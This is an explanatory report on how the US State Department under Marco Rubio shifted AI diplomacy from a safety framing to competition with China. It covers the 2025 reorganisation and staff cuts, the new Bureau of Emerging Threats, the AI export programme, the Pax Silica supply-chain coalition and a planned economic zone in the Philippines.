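# Marco Rubio's State Department and AI policy since 2025

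## AI at the State Department before 2025, and Rubio's record on China

Marco Rubio, a Republican senator from Florida since 2011, became Secretary of State in January 2025. As head of the State Department, he oversees much of what the United States tells other governments about artificial intelligence. Under President Joe Biden, the department had treated AI chiefly as a source of shared risks that governments should manage through common norms, testing and institutions (the safety framing). Rubio's department has treated it chiefly as a contest with China for technological lead, markets and supply chains (the competitiveness framing). The two framings overlap more than either administration's speeches suggest. Biden's diplomats also wanted to stay ahead of China, and risk returned to Rubio's agenda in 2026.

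### What a foreign ministry can do about AI

A foreign ministry's diplomats negotiate statements of principle on AI with other governments and represent the country in bodies such as the United Nations and the G7, the group of seven large industrial democracies. They also help the country's companies sell abroad and warn allies against suppliers they distrust. The ministry does not build AI or regulate the companies that do.

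The State Department had years of experience with the last two in telecommunications before attention turned to AI. Since 2021 its officials have run a programme in East Asia and the Pacific that warns governments and companies about the dangers of buying undersea cables from untrusted suppliers, according to the State Department's *United States International Cyberspace & Digital Policy Strategy* (2024). Congress also set aside $500 million for the department to spend on secure telecommunications networks and semiconductor supply chains.

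Export controls require a licence to send certain goods or technology abroad, and the Commerce Department administers the ones that cover advanced AI chips. The State Department licenses arms exports and has a say when agencies review Commerce's licences, but it does not write the chip rules. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Democratic Questions for the Record* (January 2025), a senator asked Howard Lutnick, then the nominee for Commerce Secretary, how he would get AI export controls right. He replied that a presidential memorandum had directed his future department to assess the matter.

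The White House sets overall AI policy. Biden's executive order of October 2023 gave the State Department the job of strengthening American leadership on AI abroad. This arrangement continued under President Donald Trump. Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science office, testified to the Senate on the administration's AI Action Plan in September 2025, according to a later set of the Senate Commerce Committee's *Democratic Questions for the Record* (2025).

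Rubio accepted this division of labour at his confirmation hearing in January 2025. He told senators that trade would mostly go through the Commerce Department, and that the State Department would contribute through an economic under secretary and a bureau (Senate Foreign Relations Committee, *The Nomination of Hon. Marco Rubio to Be U.S. Secretary of State*, 2025).

### The offices Rubio inherited

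The State Department created its first office to coordinate cyber issues in 2011. In June 2019, during Trump's first term, it told Congress that it wanted a full bureau limited to cybersecurity and the security aspects of emerging technology. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, objected that the department had not consulted other agencies or supported the plan with data. Love-Grayer (2025) described these objections in *Cyber Diplomacy*, GAO's testimony to a House subcommittee.

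The Biden administration chose a broader approach. In April 2022 State opened the Bureau of Cyberspace and Digital Policy (CDP), led by a Senate-confirmed ambassador-at-large. One policy unit handled security in cyberspace, another handled telecommunications networks and their supply chains, and a third, for digital freedom, worked on privacy, human rights and internet access. When Rubio reorganised the department in April 2025, the online law and policy journal Just Security described the bureau's creation as one of the Biden administration's efforts to restore and expand American diplomacy. The expansion was modest, as CDP had about $24 million and 108 positions in each of the fiscal years 2023 and 2024.

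CDP shared responsibility for AI with the Office of the Special Envoy for Critical and Emerging Technology, which State added in January 2023. The new office led strategy on AI, quantum computing and biotechnology. It reported directly to the Secretary, while CDP reported to the deputy. CDP officials told the auditors that the two overlapped, for instance where AI policy involved wider questions of internet governance. In practice, both were overseen by Nathaniel Fick, a former Marine officer and software executive who became CDP's first ambassador in 2022.

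It is hard to say how much the new structure achieved. By March 2025 CDP had trained more than 250 cyber and digital officers, a real gain for a department that wanted one in every embassy. But Love-Grayer testified that it was too early to tell whether the bureau was making measurable progress towards its strategy's goals.

### The safety framing in its own words

The Biden-era diplomacy grew out of promises that companies had made at home. In July 2023 seven leading AI developers made voluntary commitments to the White House, and eight more companies joined in September. Fick explained the commitments that November at a Senate Foreign Relations Committee hearing, published as *U.S. Leadership on Artificial Intelligence in an Era of Strategic Competition* (2024). He said the companies had agreed to keep their models from returning the most dangerous results (safety), protect the models from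 hackers and others (security), and help users tell AI-generated content from everything else (trust).

American diplomats then took these promises to the G7. In October 2023, after negotiations led by Japan, the G7's leaders released a voluntary international code of conduct for organisations developing advanced AI. Developers were to "identify, evaluate, and mitigate risks across the AI lifecycle", report publicly what their systems could and could not do, share information about incidents and, where technically feasible, watermark AI-generated content. State planned to win support for the code from countries and companies beyond the G7, one by one.

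At a summit in Britain in November 2023, the United States and 27 other countries signed the Bletchley Declaration, which encourages developers of the most advanced models to be transparent and accountable. The American and British AI Safety Institutes, government bodies that evaluate such models, later signed a memorandum of understanding. The State Department's 2024 strategy presented that memorandum as the start of a longer effort to reach "a global consensus on the scientific underpinnings of AI safety". The department also promoted a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI. Fick told senators that one of the declaration's founding principles was a human in the loop for any lethal system.

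The widest agreement came at the United Nations in March 2024, when the General Assembly adopted, without a vote, an American-led resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI systems for sustainable development. More than 120 countries co-sponsored it, including China. China's co-sponsorship reflected both the broad appeal of the safety framing and how little the non-binding resolution required of any country.

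In November 2024 the Commerce and State Departments hosted the first meeting of a smaller, more technical group, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, in San Francisco. Its members, which included Britain, Japan and the European Union but not China, planned to develop common methods for testing advanced models. The American institute was part of Commerce, so State could again bring foreign governments together while another department supplied the expertise.

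The State Department set out its approach most fully in its strategy of May 2024. Antony Blinken, Rubio's predecessor, built the strategy around "digital solidarity", which the department defined as a willingness to work together on shared goals, help partners build capacity and give mutual support. The passage on AI begins with benefits, from food security to disaster preparedness, then lists many dangers, including that AI might worsen inequality and discrimination, invade privacy, help hackers and improve authoritarian governments' surveillance tools. *A New Future for Digital Solidarity*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, described the strategy as multilateral and centred on human rights.

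### Competition with China was already policy

That reading is right about the strategy's tone but incomplete. The strategy also named China as the broadest, most active and most persistent cyber threat to American networks, and accused Beijing of distorting markets in favour of suppliers that compromise their customers' security. It also described technical standards as an area of economic and strategic competition.

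Fick was blunter in person at the 2023 Senate Foreign Relations Committee hearing, where senators from both parties asked what good voluntary norms would do against governments that ignore binding ones. James Risch, the committee's senior Republican, asked whether anyone thought China or Russia would comply. Fick did not claim that they would. He said the United States had to run faster than its rivals, and that export controls should keep the most advanced semiconductors out of their hands. Norms had the narrower purpose of getting a broad coalition to agree on responsible behaviour, so that a government that broke the rules would stand out and Washington would have the legitimacy to criticise it.

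He also gave a competitive reason for keeping the company commitments voluntary. Binding rules take longer to write, and he said the country could not afford to "hamstring our innovative competitive advantage" in a race with geopolitical adversaries. American innovation was to remain the "North Star" of the effort.

Biden's diplomats opposed European regulation for the same reason. Fick criticised the European Union's draft AI Act because it predated ChatGPT and because he thought it would deter people from starting AI businesses in Europe. He had made this case to President Emmanuel Macron of France the week before. He also rejected digital sovereignty, a government's aim of keeping its data, infrastructure and AI under its own control, even when close allies pursued it. The 2024 strategy committed the department to keep arguing against digital services taxes and rules that force companies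 to store data locally.

Much of what Rubio's department would later say about China and European rules had precedents, but Biden's officials gave more weight to common international rules. They saw these rules as one way to win, and put much of their diplomatic effort into getting other countries to sign them. An official who thought international rules mostly constrained the United States would have little reason to continue that effort, and Rubio came to the job with views close to that.

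### Rubio on China before he took office

Rubio was a member of the committee that questioned Fick in 2023, though he is not listed among the senators present. His own work on technology began with industry. In February 2019, as chairman of the Senate's small business committee, he published a report on "Made in China 2025", Beijing's plan to lead the world in ten advanced industries, and argued that the United States could not avoid having an industrial policy of its own. His September 2024 follow-up, *The World China Made*, assessed how far the plan had succeeded.

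Rubio's best-known law on China is the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act of 2021, which he worked on with the Democrat Jeff Merkley. It bars goods from the Xinjiang region unless the importer can show that they were made without forced labour. Rubio argued that the abuse of the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people, was also an unfair trade practice, because slave labour let China undersell everyone else. China had already sanctioned him in 2020.

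Rubio's prepared text for his confirmation hearing, *SFRC Confirmation Hearing Opening Remarks* (Rubio, 2025), does not mention AI. He used it mostly to attack the assumptions behind the kind of diplomacy Fick had practised. Rubio argued that after the Cold War, Washington had put a "liberal world order" ahead of its own interests, and that China had joined that order, taken the benefits and ignored the obligations. He concluded that the postwar order was "not just obsolete; it is now a weapon being used against us". Every dollar, programme and policy, he said, would now have to make America safer, stronger or more prosperous.

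An agreement on AI safety could still pass the test of making America safer, but its supporters would now have to show that it does. Blinken's department saw taking part in international bodies as good in itself, or at least as a way to stop adversaries from gaining influence in America's absence. Rubio told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that he was not against multilateral organisations so long as they served the national interest, and that none should hold a veto over American security.

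Much of Rubio's five-hour confirmation hearing was about China, PBS reported in *Marco Rubio testifies at Senate hearing for secretary of state confirmation*. Rubio described the country's ruling Communist Party as the most dangerous near-peer adversary the United States had ever faced and, among other things, a "technological adversary and competitor". He warned that within ten years Americans might depend on Beijing's permission for almost everything that mattered to them, from blood pressure medicine to films. He proposed a largely domestic remedy, which was to rebuild industrial capacity and ensure that key industries had supply chains at home or in reliable allied countries. He blamed earlier American governments at least as much as China, which in his view had done what any country would do given the same opportunities. He also said that China would remain rich and powerful, and that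 the United States would have to deal with it for the sake of peace.

AI came up only in answers about other subjects. Asked about AUKUS, the defence pact with Australia and Britain, Rubio called it "almost a blueprint" for small groups of allies that could cooperate on critical minerals and sensitive technologies, and gave AI as an example. He said the point was to give close allies quicker access to technology that the United States would not want an adversary to have. In an answer on energy, he predicted that AI would need a tremendous amount of power and agreed that energy should be a centrepiece of foreign policy. He also hoped that AI tools might let his staff do three times as much work. He did not treat AI as a danger in its own right in any of these exchanges.

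Christopher Coons, a Democrat, worried that leaving UN bodies would let rivals draft technical standards. Rubio agreed that the United States had to be engaged there, but said that standards also spread through equipment sales. Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, was selling surveillance and network packages to cities across Africa. Once its equipment was in place, he said, every later technology that ran on those networks would have to follow Huawei's standards, even though no international organisation had chosen them. If that is how standards get made, selling American systems abroad does more to shape them than negotiating texts in Geneva or New York. Biden's officials had also worried about Chinese vendors, but they had much more faith in negotiated texts.

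### A second post

Since May 2025, when he replaced Mike Waltz, Rubio has been Trump's national security adviser as well as secretary of state. Only Henry Kissinger, in the 1970s, had held both posts at once. The adviser runs the staff of the National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates departments and prepares decisions for the president. Rubio had told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, in a discussion of aid to fragile states, that even a good law fails unless someone is in charge of it, and that the council's steering committee was the place to coordinate the work.

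Rubio's post as national security adviser may matter more for AI than his post as Secretary of State. Commerce, State and the Pentagon can disagree about chip exports, and when they do, the Secretary of State is one voice among several. The national security adviser can decide when the question comes up, who attends the meetings and how the options are presented to the president. But he cannot approve chip licences, and other White House officials, including Kratsios, also advise the president on AI. Soon after Rubio took over, the administration removed a large part of the National Security Council's staff, which left him with fewer people to carry out the role.

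## 2025: new priorities, a new structure and new officials

### The change of framing

The first clear sign of the new approach came three weeks after Trump's inauguration, at the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. Sixty-one countries and regional blocs, including China, signed a closing statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States refused. Vice President JD Vance set out the administration's position at the summit. He said the AI future would not be "won by hand-wringing about safety" (*JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU*). He also attacked European rules on online content and data privacy as a burden on American companies.

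The summit statement that the United States and Britain refused to sign was very short and mostly about access to AI, jobs, the environment and international cooperation, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*. Several reports, including Semafor's *US, UK refuse to sign AI safety declaration at international summit* (2025), overstated its contents by treating it as a safety agreement. The French hosts had moved the summit away from safety and towards investment and adoption. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity", and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, urged governments not to sign because the text was so vague. Britain refused partly because it thought the statement did too little on national security.

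The United States reportedly objected to the declaration's emphasis on multilateralism and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. Its refusal to sign is therefore weak evidence that Washington had stopped caring about dangerous AI, and much better evidence that it had lost interest in common norms. *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration* (Business Recorder, 2025) lists making AI "safe, secure and trustworthy" among the text's priorities, a phrase American diplomats had put in their own UN resolution eleven months earlier.

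The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), published in July, turned this attitude into instructions for federal agencies. Kratsios, Rubio and David Sacks, Trump's special adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, signed it. Rubio therefore shares responsibility for the plan, although he signed as national security adviser, not as Secretary of State.

The plan's international chapter aims mainly to get other countries to adopt American AI, from chips and models to technical standards, and to stop adversaries from benefiting from American technology. State is to help the Commerce Department arrange export deals, and both departments are to use American seats in international bodies to argue for rules that favour innovation and "counter authoritarian influence". State also leads work on a strategy for persuading allies to match American export controls. If an ally sells what Washington restricts,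 the plan recommends pressure through tariffs and the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends American controls to goods made abroad with American technology.

The plan allows for like-minded countries to work together on AI, but says too many international efforts have produced burdensome regulation or vague "codes of conduct", or have come under the influence of Chinese companies. It lists the G7, whose code of conduct Blinken's department had promoted, among the bodies involved.

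The plan still addresses risk but leaves it mostly to other departments. It warns that the most powerful models may soon help people carry out cyberattacks or develop chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It assigns testing for these dangers to Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the renamed AI Safety Institute, working with the developers. The plan names no role for State in that testing, though it does foresee work with allies on biosecurity to screen customers who order synthetic genetic material. Diplomats had been expected under Biden to spread common testing methods abroad, but the plan made their main work winning customers for American AI and tightening export controls.

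Chatham House's *Trump's AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) makes its argument in its title, and the Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines* finds that partners appear largely as potential buyers or as obstacles to be brought into compliance. This fairly describes most of the chapter. The approach also has a practical weakness, because a government that wants control over its own AI may not want to depend on an American provider. Chatham House notes that Chinese companies offer such governments an attractive alternative in open models like Qwen and DeepSeek. The White House responded to these models by encouraging American companies to release leading open models of their own.

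The administration took the same position at the United Nations in September 2025. The State Department runs the US mission there, but Kratsios, from the White House, was the principal US delegate at a Security Council debate on AI. He rejected all attempts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI", according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, described a change in tone from earlier US statements. Kratsios repeated the point in February 2026 and added that AI governance "must be local" (*Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*).

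Axios (2025) concluded that the United States might stay out of any global agreement on handling AI disasters. But the administration was still open to some multilateral projects involving AI. In his UN speech that September, Trump called for stronger enforcement of the treaty banning biological weapons, and State has since been working on his idea of an AI system to verify compliance. This fits the test Rubio set for international bodies at his confirmation hearing.

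### The reorganisation of April 2025

Vance and the White House made these statements, while Rubio's most distinctive contribution in 2025 was reorganizing the offices that would carry out the policy. On 22 April he announced a plan to reduce the department's 734 bureaus and offices to 602 and cut its staff in the United States by 15%. In an email to staff obtained by Amiri, Lee and Knickmeyer (2025, *Marco Rubio unveils massive State Department overhaul*), he argued that the country could not win "the battle for the 21st century" with a bureaucracy that stifled innovation and wasted scarce resources. In a public statement, he called the department bloated and unable to do its job "in this new era of great power competition" (quoted in Weber, 2025, *Rubio downgrades cyber-AI office in major State Dept. reorganization*). Risch welcomed the plan, but Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the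 House Foreign Affairs Committee, said that Rubio was discarding work he had supported as a senator.

In the most visible change for technology, Rubio moved CDP from the deputy secretary to the under secretary responsible for economic growth, energy and the environment. FedScoop's *State Department reorganization impacts science, cyber bureaus* reported that he also closed the separate office of the Secretary's science and technology adviser. The office of the special envoy for technology was missing from the new organisation chart.

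The April announcement did not explain what would happen to the work of the two offices. Under a July notice to Congress, CDP was to absorb both sets of functions, according to FedScoop. On paper, CDP lost rank but gained responsibility for AI strategy. The merger also ended the overlap between CDP and the special envoy's office.

But Rubio created a new overlap at the same time. A Bureau of Emerging Threats, in the department's arms control branch, would deal with cybersecurity and the spread of AI as security problems. CDP would report to the under secretary responsible for the economy, and the new bureau to the under secretary responsible for weapons and international security.

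Adam Segal, who directs the digital policy programme at the Council on Foreign Relations, told Cybersecurity Dive that the plan would lead to "fragmentation and turf battles", which CDP had been created partly to prevent. He sees countering cyber threats and helping other countries build digital networks as parts of the same job. For example, a diplomat who persuades a government to avoid a Chinese network supplier usually makes both security and commercial arguments.

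Chris Painter, the top American cyber diplomat from 2011 to 2017, was more worried about CDP's loss of rank. He expected hard security questions to get less attention under an economic official. He also said the split was the opposite of what Congress had ordered when it wrote CDP's responsibilities into law. Angus King, an independent senator who had co-chaired the commission that first proposed the bureau, made a similar legal objection in Nextgov/FCW's *State Department moves cyber and intelligence bureaus under agencywide reorg*. He warned that a mainly economic focus would weaken CDP's authority on national security.

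Rubio's complaint about bloat is a weak answer to them, because CDP was small and only three years old. The complaint fits the special envoy's office better.

His argument about great-power competition is more relevant, and his officials developed it later. Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary who oversees the Bureau of Emerging Threats, told senators in *Arms Control and Transforming International Security Functions at the State Department* (2026) that the old department had failed to anticipate how adversaries might turn new technology into weapons. His position gives him an interest in saying so, and he gave too little credit to CDP, which had taken a leading part in calling out Chinese hacking of American infrastructure. Still, there is a reasonable case for having some diplomats work only on security threats, so that trade promotion cannot crowd out that work. Rubio's version looks like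 a return to the security bureau that the first Trump administration had wanted, with CDP kept alongside it for commercial and digital policy.

### The cuts of July 2025

The layoffs began on 11 July, after the Supreme Court let the administration proceed with plans to shrink the federal workforce. Bloomberg's *State Department Starts Laying Off 1,300 Staff in Major Purge* (2025) reported layoffs of 1,107 civil servants and 246 foreign service officers on domestic assignments. Nearly 3,000 people were to leave in total, including other departures.

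CDP lost staff who worked on relations with individual countries and regions, strategy, and communications, according to Nextgov/FCW's *State Department cuts hit cyber diplomats doing international engagements* (2025). The special envoy's office also lost staff. FedScoop's sources had not expected the layoffs in either place. The exact number at CDP is uncertain, but Slangpress, a news aggregator, gives a second-hand figure of nine to eleven, which would be about a tenth of the bureau's positions.

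The dismissals came while other senior people were leaving and the department was dividing up CDP's work, which made a loss of that size more damaging than it would normally be. Fick had left in January, Jennifer Bachus was acting head of the bureau, and Steve Lang, the ambassador who coordinated international communications policy, left on 25 July. Experts told Cybersecurity Dive that the break-up would make it harder to unite other countries against Russian and Chinese hackers and to counter the two governments' influence on digital policy. They were concerned about relationships as much as headcount, because officials take years to build contacts in foreign governments and CDP had just dismissed some of those officials.

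### The Bureau of Emerging Threats

Rubio's new bureau formally launched eleven months after it appeared on the department's organization chart. The department notified Congress of its creation in March 2026, the same day the White House published a framework asking Congress for "minimally burdensome" AI laws. ABC News' *State Department launches effort to counter cyberattacks, AI risks from Iran, others* listed five offices, covering cybersecurity, critical infrastructure, disruptive technology, space security and threat assessment. Officials named China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and foreign terrorist groups as the main concerns. The launch came a few weeks after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, which has a long record of cyberattacks on American targets.

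DiNanno said the bureau's work on AI was to promote American AI security as an international "gold standard" and to try to impose costs on adversaries who use AI maliciously. He did not mention accidents or systems that behave in ways their American developers did not intend, though Biden's diplomats had included such risks in their work. The new bureau brought AI risk back into the department's structure in a narrower form, limited to threats from hostile governments and groups.

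It is too early to say how well the bureau works. At the launch, the department had not revealed the bureau's budget or staffing, or how it would work with the agencies that already handle cybersecurity, according to Computer Weekly's *US government launches Bureau of Emerging Threats*. Jacob Krell, of the security firm Suzu Labs, told the magazine that it made sense to consider cyber, AI and space alongside conventional and nuclear weapons, but doubted that diplomats could move fast enough.

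The division of labour with CDP was still unclear. DiNanno said that his bureau leads the department's work on national security threats in cyberspace "alongside" CDP. Segal and Painter had warned about this kind of shared leadership, though it does not show that the two bureaus are in conflict. A former cyber diplomat raised that possibility again the same month in Inside Cybersecurity's *State Dept.'s new Bureau of Emerging Threats may conflict with existing structure* (2026).

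### The officials in charge

Jacob Helberg, the Under Secretary for Economic Affairs, has the broadest role in promoting American technology. Before taking office, he was a senior adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, a data analysis company with large defence contracts, and invested in technology companies. He also founded the Hill & Valley Forum, which brings together Silicon Valley executives and members of Congress, and sat on a congressional commission on economic and security relations with China from 2022 to 2024, according to the Milken Institute's *Jacob Helberg*.

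Helberg told senators in June 2025 that his top priority was winning the strategic competition with China. In his opening statement (*Statement of Jacob S. Helberg*, 2025), he proposed using American industry "as a diplomatic instrument". His first task would be to build a secure technology supply chain around large flagship projects, with help from the government's development finance agency. He would also direct foreign investment into American factories, mines and energy projects, and help American companies compete with Chinese state-backed companies in other markets. He said that countries using AI were leaping ahead economically, but did not mention AI's dangers or CDP, which he was about to oversee. The statement was only two pages long, but it did nothing to ease Painter's worry about putting security work under an economic official.

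The Senate confirmed Helberg on 7 October 2025, and Vance swore him in ten days later. His first large project, the Pax Silica coalition on AI supply chains, came in December. He also oversees the department's bureau for economic and business affairs and its bureau for oceans, environment and science.

CDP's top post, ambassador-at-large for cyberspace and digital policy, had been vacant since January 2025 when Trump nominated Adam Cassady in March 2026. The Senate confirmed him on 7 August by 51 votes to 47, as part of a package of more than 70 nominees. Cassady was deputy head of the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, the part of the Commerce Department that advises the president on telecommunications. Before that he spent more than four years at the Federal Communications Commission, including as chief of staff to a commissioner, according to MeriTalk's *Senate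 Confirms Adam Cassady as State's Cyber Ambassador*.

Cassady's experience suits the parts of CDP that deal with networks and their suppliers, but it is less of a guide to how he will handle AI. At his hearing in April, he said he did not yet have a strong view on whether the United States should sell advanced chips to China but would develop one quickly. Matishak (2026), in *US cyber ambassador nominee Cassady confirmed in Senate*, thought it unclear how much influence Cassady would have in a bureau that had lost staff and some of its responsibilities. He ranks lower in the hierarchy than Fick did, and a second bureau now also works on cyber threats.

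On the security side, DiNanno was the first Senate-confirmed head of the enlarged arms control branch. When he testified in March 2026, he oversaw five bureaus with a combined annual budget of $9.1 billion, most of it foreign assistance. Besides Emerging Threats, the bureaus cover arms control and nonproliferation, counterterrorism, narcotics and law enforcement, and military affairs. The nonproliferation bureau also helps keep sensitive technology away from rivals. DiNanno said visa denials on these grounds more than doubled in 2025 and mainly affected Chinese nationals.

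Anny Vu led the Bureau of Emerging Threats at its launch as senior bureau official, a role that does not require Senate confirmation. She is a career diplomat who had recently run the American embassy in Beijing as chargé d'affaires. The Space Symposium's *Anny Vu* also lists posts as deputy China coordinator and as political chief at the American Institute in Taiwan, the unofficial US mission there. During Trump's first term she was the National Security Council's senior director for international organisations. Helberg had also spent years working on China, but not as a diplomat.

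### AI inside the department

Rubio has also wanted his own staff to use AI more. On 30 September 2025 the department published a data and AI strategy for 2026 built around StateChat, its internal chatbot, and AI.State, a central library of AI resources. It also planned to use autonomous systems for administrative tasks, emergency responses and the oversight of foreign aid. *State Department Releases 2026 AI Strategy to Equip Diplomats With New Tools* (Jamison, 2025) quoted Rubio as saying that "winning the AI race is nonnegotiable", a line he had used about the AI Action Plan in July. By October 2026 the department had trained roughly 55,000 people in generative AI over two years, according to Nextgov/FCW's *How the State Department is Putting AI to Work*, a page sponsored by technology vendors. It is hard to tell from that number whether the tools improve diplomats' work. *Tech Diplomacy,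 Interrupted*, in the newsletter notsoforeignpolicy, complained that the department wanted AI agents after firing the people who might understand them. This criticism is unfair to the staff who run StateChat, but a chatbot cannot replace an official who knows which foreign ministry to call about a cyberattack.

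## Promoting American AI and securing its supply chain, July 2025 to July 2026

### The export programme

On 23 July 2025 Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (Federal Register, 2025), to sell American AI abroad in "full-stack" packages of chips, cloud services, models and applications. Groups of companies propose a package, name the countries they want to sell it to, and explain who will build, own and run the data centres. The Commerce Secretary chooses among the proposals after consulting Rubio and other officials. The winners get priority access to government loans, loan guarantees, equity investment and insurance against political risk.

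Rubio's role is mostly finance and persuasion. As Secretary of State, he chairs the Economic Diplomacy Action Group, which coordinates the agencies that provide the financing. He is also responsible for a government-wide strategy to promote American AI and technical standards, and for encouraging partner countries to adopt rules that suit American systems. His staff are to look for foreign regulations that make American products harder to sell. Biden created the group by presidential memorandum in June 2024, so Trump's order mainly gave an existing body a specific product to promote.

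State's results are hard to measure. The order gave Commerce 90 days to set up the programme but gave State no deadline or sales target. A year later, *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm* (Chavez, 2026) still described the programme as a possible way to test new promises to allies.

A separate deal with the United Arab Emirates suggests that buyers want assurance of continued access to American chips. The Trump administration has promised the Emirates that access, and in return they accept security standards, audits and joint oversight. After the partnership's first working group met in spring 2026, officials called this promise "ironclad". It is not a law, as Chavez notes, so a later administration could withdraw it.

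In February 2026 the United States also offered AI funding to Asia-Pacific economies. At the AI summit in India that month, Kratsios offered to help other countries achieve strategic autonomy (Kerry 2026, *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes*). These offers partly answer Chatham House's complaint that the AI Action Plan aimed to win customers more than partners, but the autonomy Kratsios offered still depends on American suppliers.

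### Pax Silica

Helberg's Pax Silica (Latin for "silicon peace") aims to secure everything needed to make and run the AI systems that the export programme is meant to sell. Seven countries signed its declaration in Washington on 12 December 2025: the United States, Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea.

Helberg's case starts with AI's dependence on chips, which in turn depend on refined minerals. China is a dominant supplier of those minerals, so even a country with excellent chip designers can be vulnerable if Beijing restricts the supply. ORF America's *Pax Silica Will Under-Deliver without Further Steps* traces the initiative to Helberg's older view that competition with China over computing power and its supply chains will shape the geopolitical order. He found another example in the war with Iran. After ship traffic through the Strait of Hormuz stopped for several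 weeks, he warned that "chokepoints, corridors, cables and ports" could become the battlefield.

The argument about dependence is strong, but the declaration does little to act on it. In *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit* (2025), published by the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, the signatories "encourage efforts" to work together on areas ranging from minerals and energy to AI models. They "intend" to cooperate on investment security and unfair trade practices, "seek" to build trusted networks and data centres, and say they will endeavour to give trusted partners access to the full range of AI technology. The text contains no budget, purchasing target or penalty, so a signatory could keep buying all its rare earths from China without breaking any rule. Australian Mining described the declaration as non-binding.

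NE Global's *U.S. launches "Pax Silica" initiative to unleash AI potential* prints a more strongly worded version. It has "coercive dependencies" where the Australian text has "excessive dependencies", and in it the signatories seek to build "only" trusted networks, free from the control of "countries or entities of concern". Neither version names China. It is unclear which version the seven governments signed, but the Australian text is the safer guide to what a signatory thinks it accepted.

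Pax Silica's loose terms made it easy to join. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates became the eighth and ninth signatories in January 2026, followed by India on 20 February, Sweden on 17 March, Finland on 16 April, the Philippines on 17 April and Norway on 6 May. The European Union, Germany and Greece signed on 23 June. Portugal, Kazakhstan and six Latin American countries (Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, Panama and Paraguay) joined around the time of a summit in Washington on 25 June, and Italy signed on 31 July. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026) counted 25 signatories by August. Lists differ on whether the Netherlands is a member. It attended the first summit without signing, but The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) included it among the members in June.

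These countries joined for different reasons. Indian commentators complained about being left out, then disagreed about what India had joined. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), some saw it as a semiconductor group and others as a "club" that could control chokepoints in the chip trade, although State had always presented it as being about AI. In the Netherlands, home of the chip-equipment maker ASML, officials and companies worried about more pressure to restrict sales to China. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) presented membership as a contribution to the EU's "tech sovereignty", a goal that Rubio's diplomats had orders to oppose in several of its forms.

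The Strategist's *Pax Silica can reshape supply chains for greater economic security* warned that Pax Silica could become a forum that "discusses everything and delivers little" unless its members agree on who refines, who manufactures and who guarantees demand. It recommended that Australia negotiate purchase agreements and joint investments in a few areas. Such commitments are probably the right test of the forum, because a mineral refinery outside China needs customers who will keep buying when Chinese prices fall, and a shared statement of principle does not provide them.

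Helberg has announced some more practical measures. One, in March 2026, was an investment consortium for energy and critical minerals, to which the United States planned to contribute $250 million. At the June summit he announced Pax Pass, which is meant to speed up shipments of AI goods through Panama by approving and checking trusted cargo in advance. Both are closer than the declaration to what The Strategist asked for, though $250 million is small for an industry in which a single advanced chip factory costs billions.

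The June summit also extended the initiative from supply chains to regulation. Thirty-five countries signed a separate statement on AI opportunity, which commits them to favour pro-growth policies over strict regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). Helberg told the summit that governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction". Biden's diplomats had instead collected signatures for texts about managing risk.

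### The zone in the Philippines

The most ambitious Pax Silica project is an "economic security zone" of about 4,000 acres (1,620 hectares) at New Clark City, north of Manila, announced in April 2026. The plan is to make semiconductors and other advanced electronics there, including components for AI data centres. Analysts quoted in Radio Free Asia's *Proposed US-led tech hub in the Philippines will secure supply chains* (2026) said the zone would mark a symbolic return by the United States to the site of its largest overseas bases.

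Under the preliminary terms, the Philippine government's Bases Conversion and Development Authority keeps the land and leases it to the United States, which is responsible for building the infrastructure and utilities. Joshua Bingcang, the authority's head, said this spares Manila from using its national budget, according to Manila Bulletin's *Philippine-US economic security zone eyes groundbreaking before Marcos steps down in 2028* (2026). The Philippines would charge no rent for the first two years, which it describes as an "in-kind contribution". More than a dozen American companies joined Helberg on a visit to the site on 18 May. He said all of them were interested in taking part but did not name them, according to tfa.ph's *Philippines rejects special US status for planned Luzon industrial hub*.

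The two governments have given conflicting accounts of the zone's legal status. During Helberg's visit, Bingcang said the United States had asked for the zone to operate under American law and for its personnel to have diplomatic immunity, and that Manila had refused. A week later Helberg denied seeking immunity, saying that his remarks had been taken out of context and that he wanted legal certainty for investors. A State Department spokesperson declined to address the discrepancy directly. A request for American law on the site of a former American base was always likely to cause trouble in the Philippines, even though companies planning factories that will run for decades want predictable rules. Manila says Philippine law will apply.

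Helberg said the governments had two years to settle the terms, and Philippine officials hope to break ground before President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. leaves office in 2028. That timetable makes it hard to believe the Philippine ambassador's estimate of up to 300,000 jobs by 2027, reported in *Pax Silica in New Clark City Could Create 300,000 Jobs for Filipinos* (Oliquino, 2026). Radio Free Asia still called the hub "proposed" in August 2026.

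The project may harm local people before it brings any benefits. Global Times' *The bill for Manila's Pax Silica 'development' is far from settled* (2026), citing the news agency AFP, reported in September that the promised investment had not arrived, while about 1,000 indigenous Aeta people in the project area faced displacement. Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper with an interest in the project's failure. Its point about investment is weak, since nobody had expected factories within five months, but the risk of displacement is more serious.

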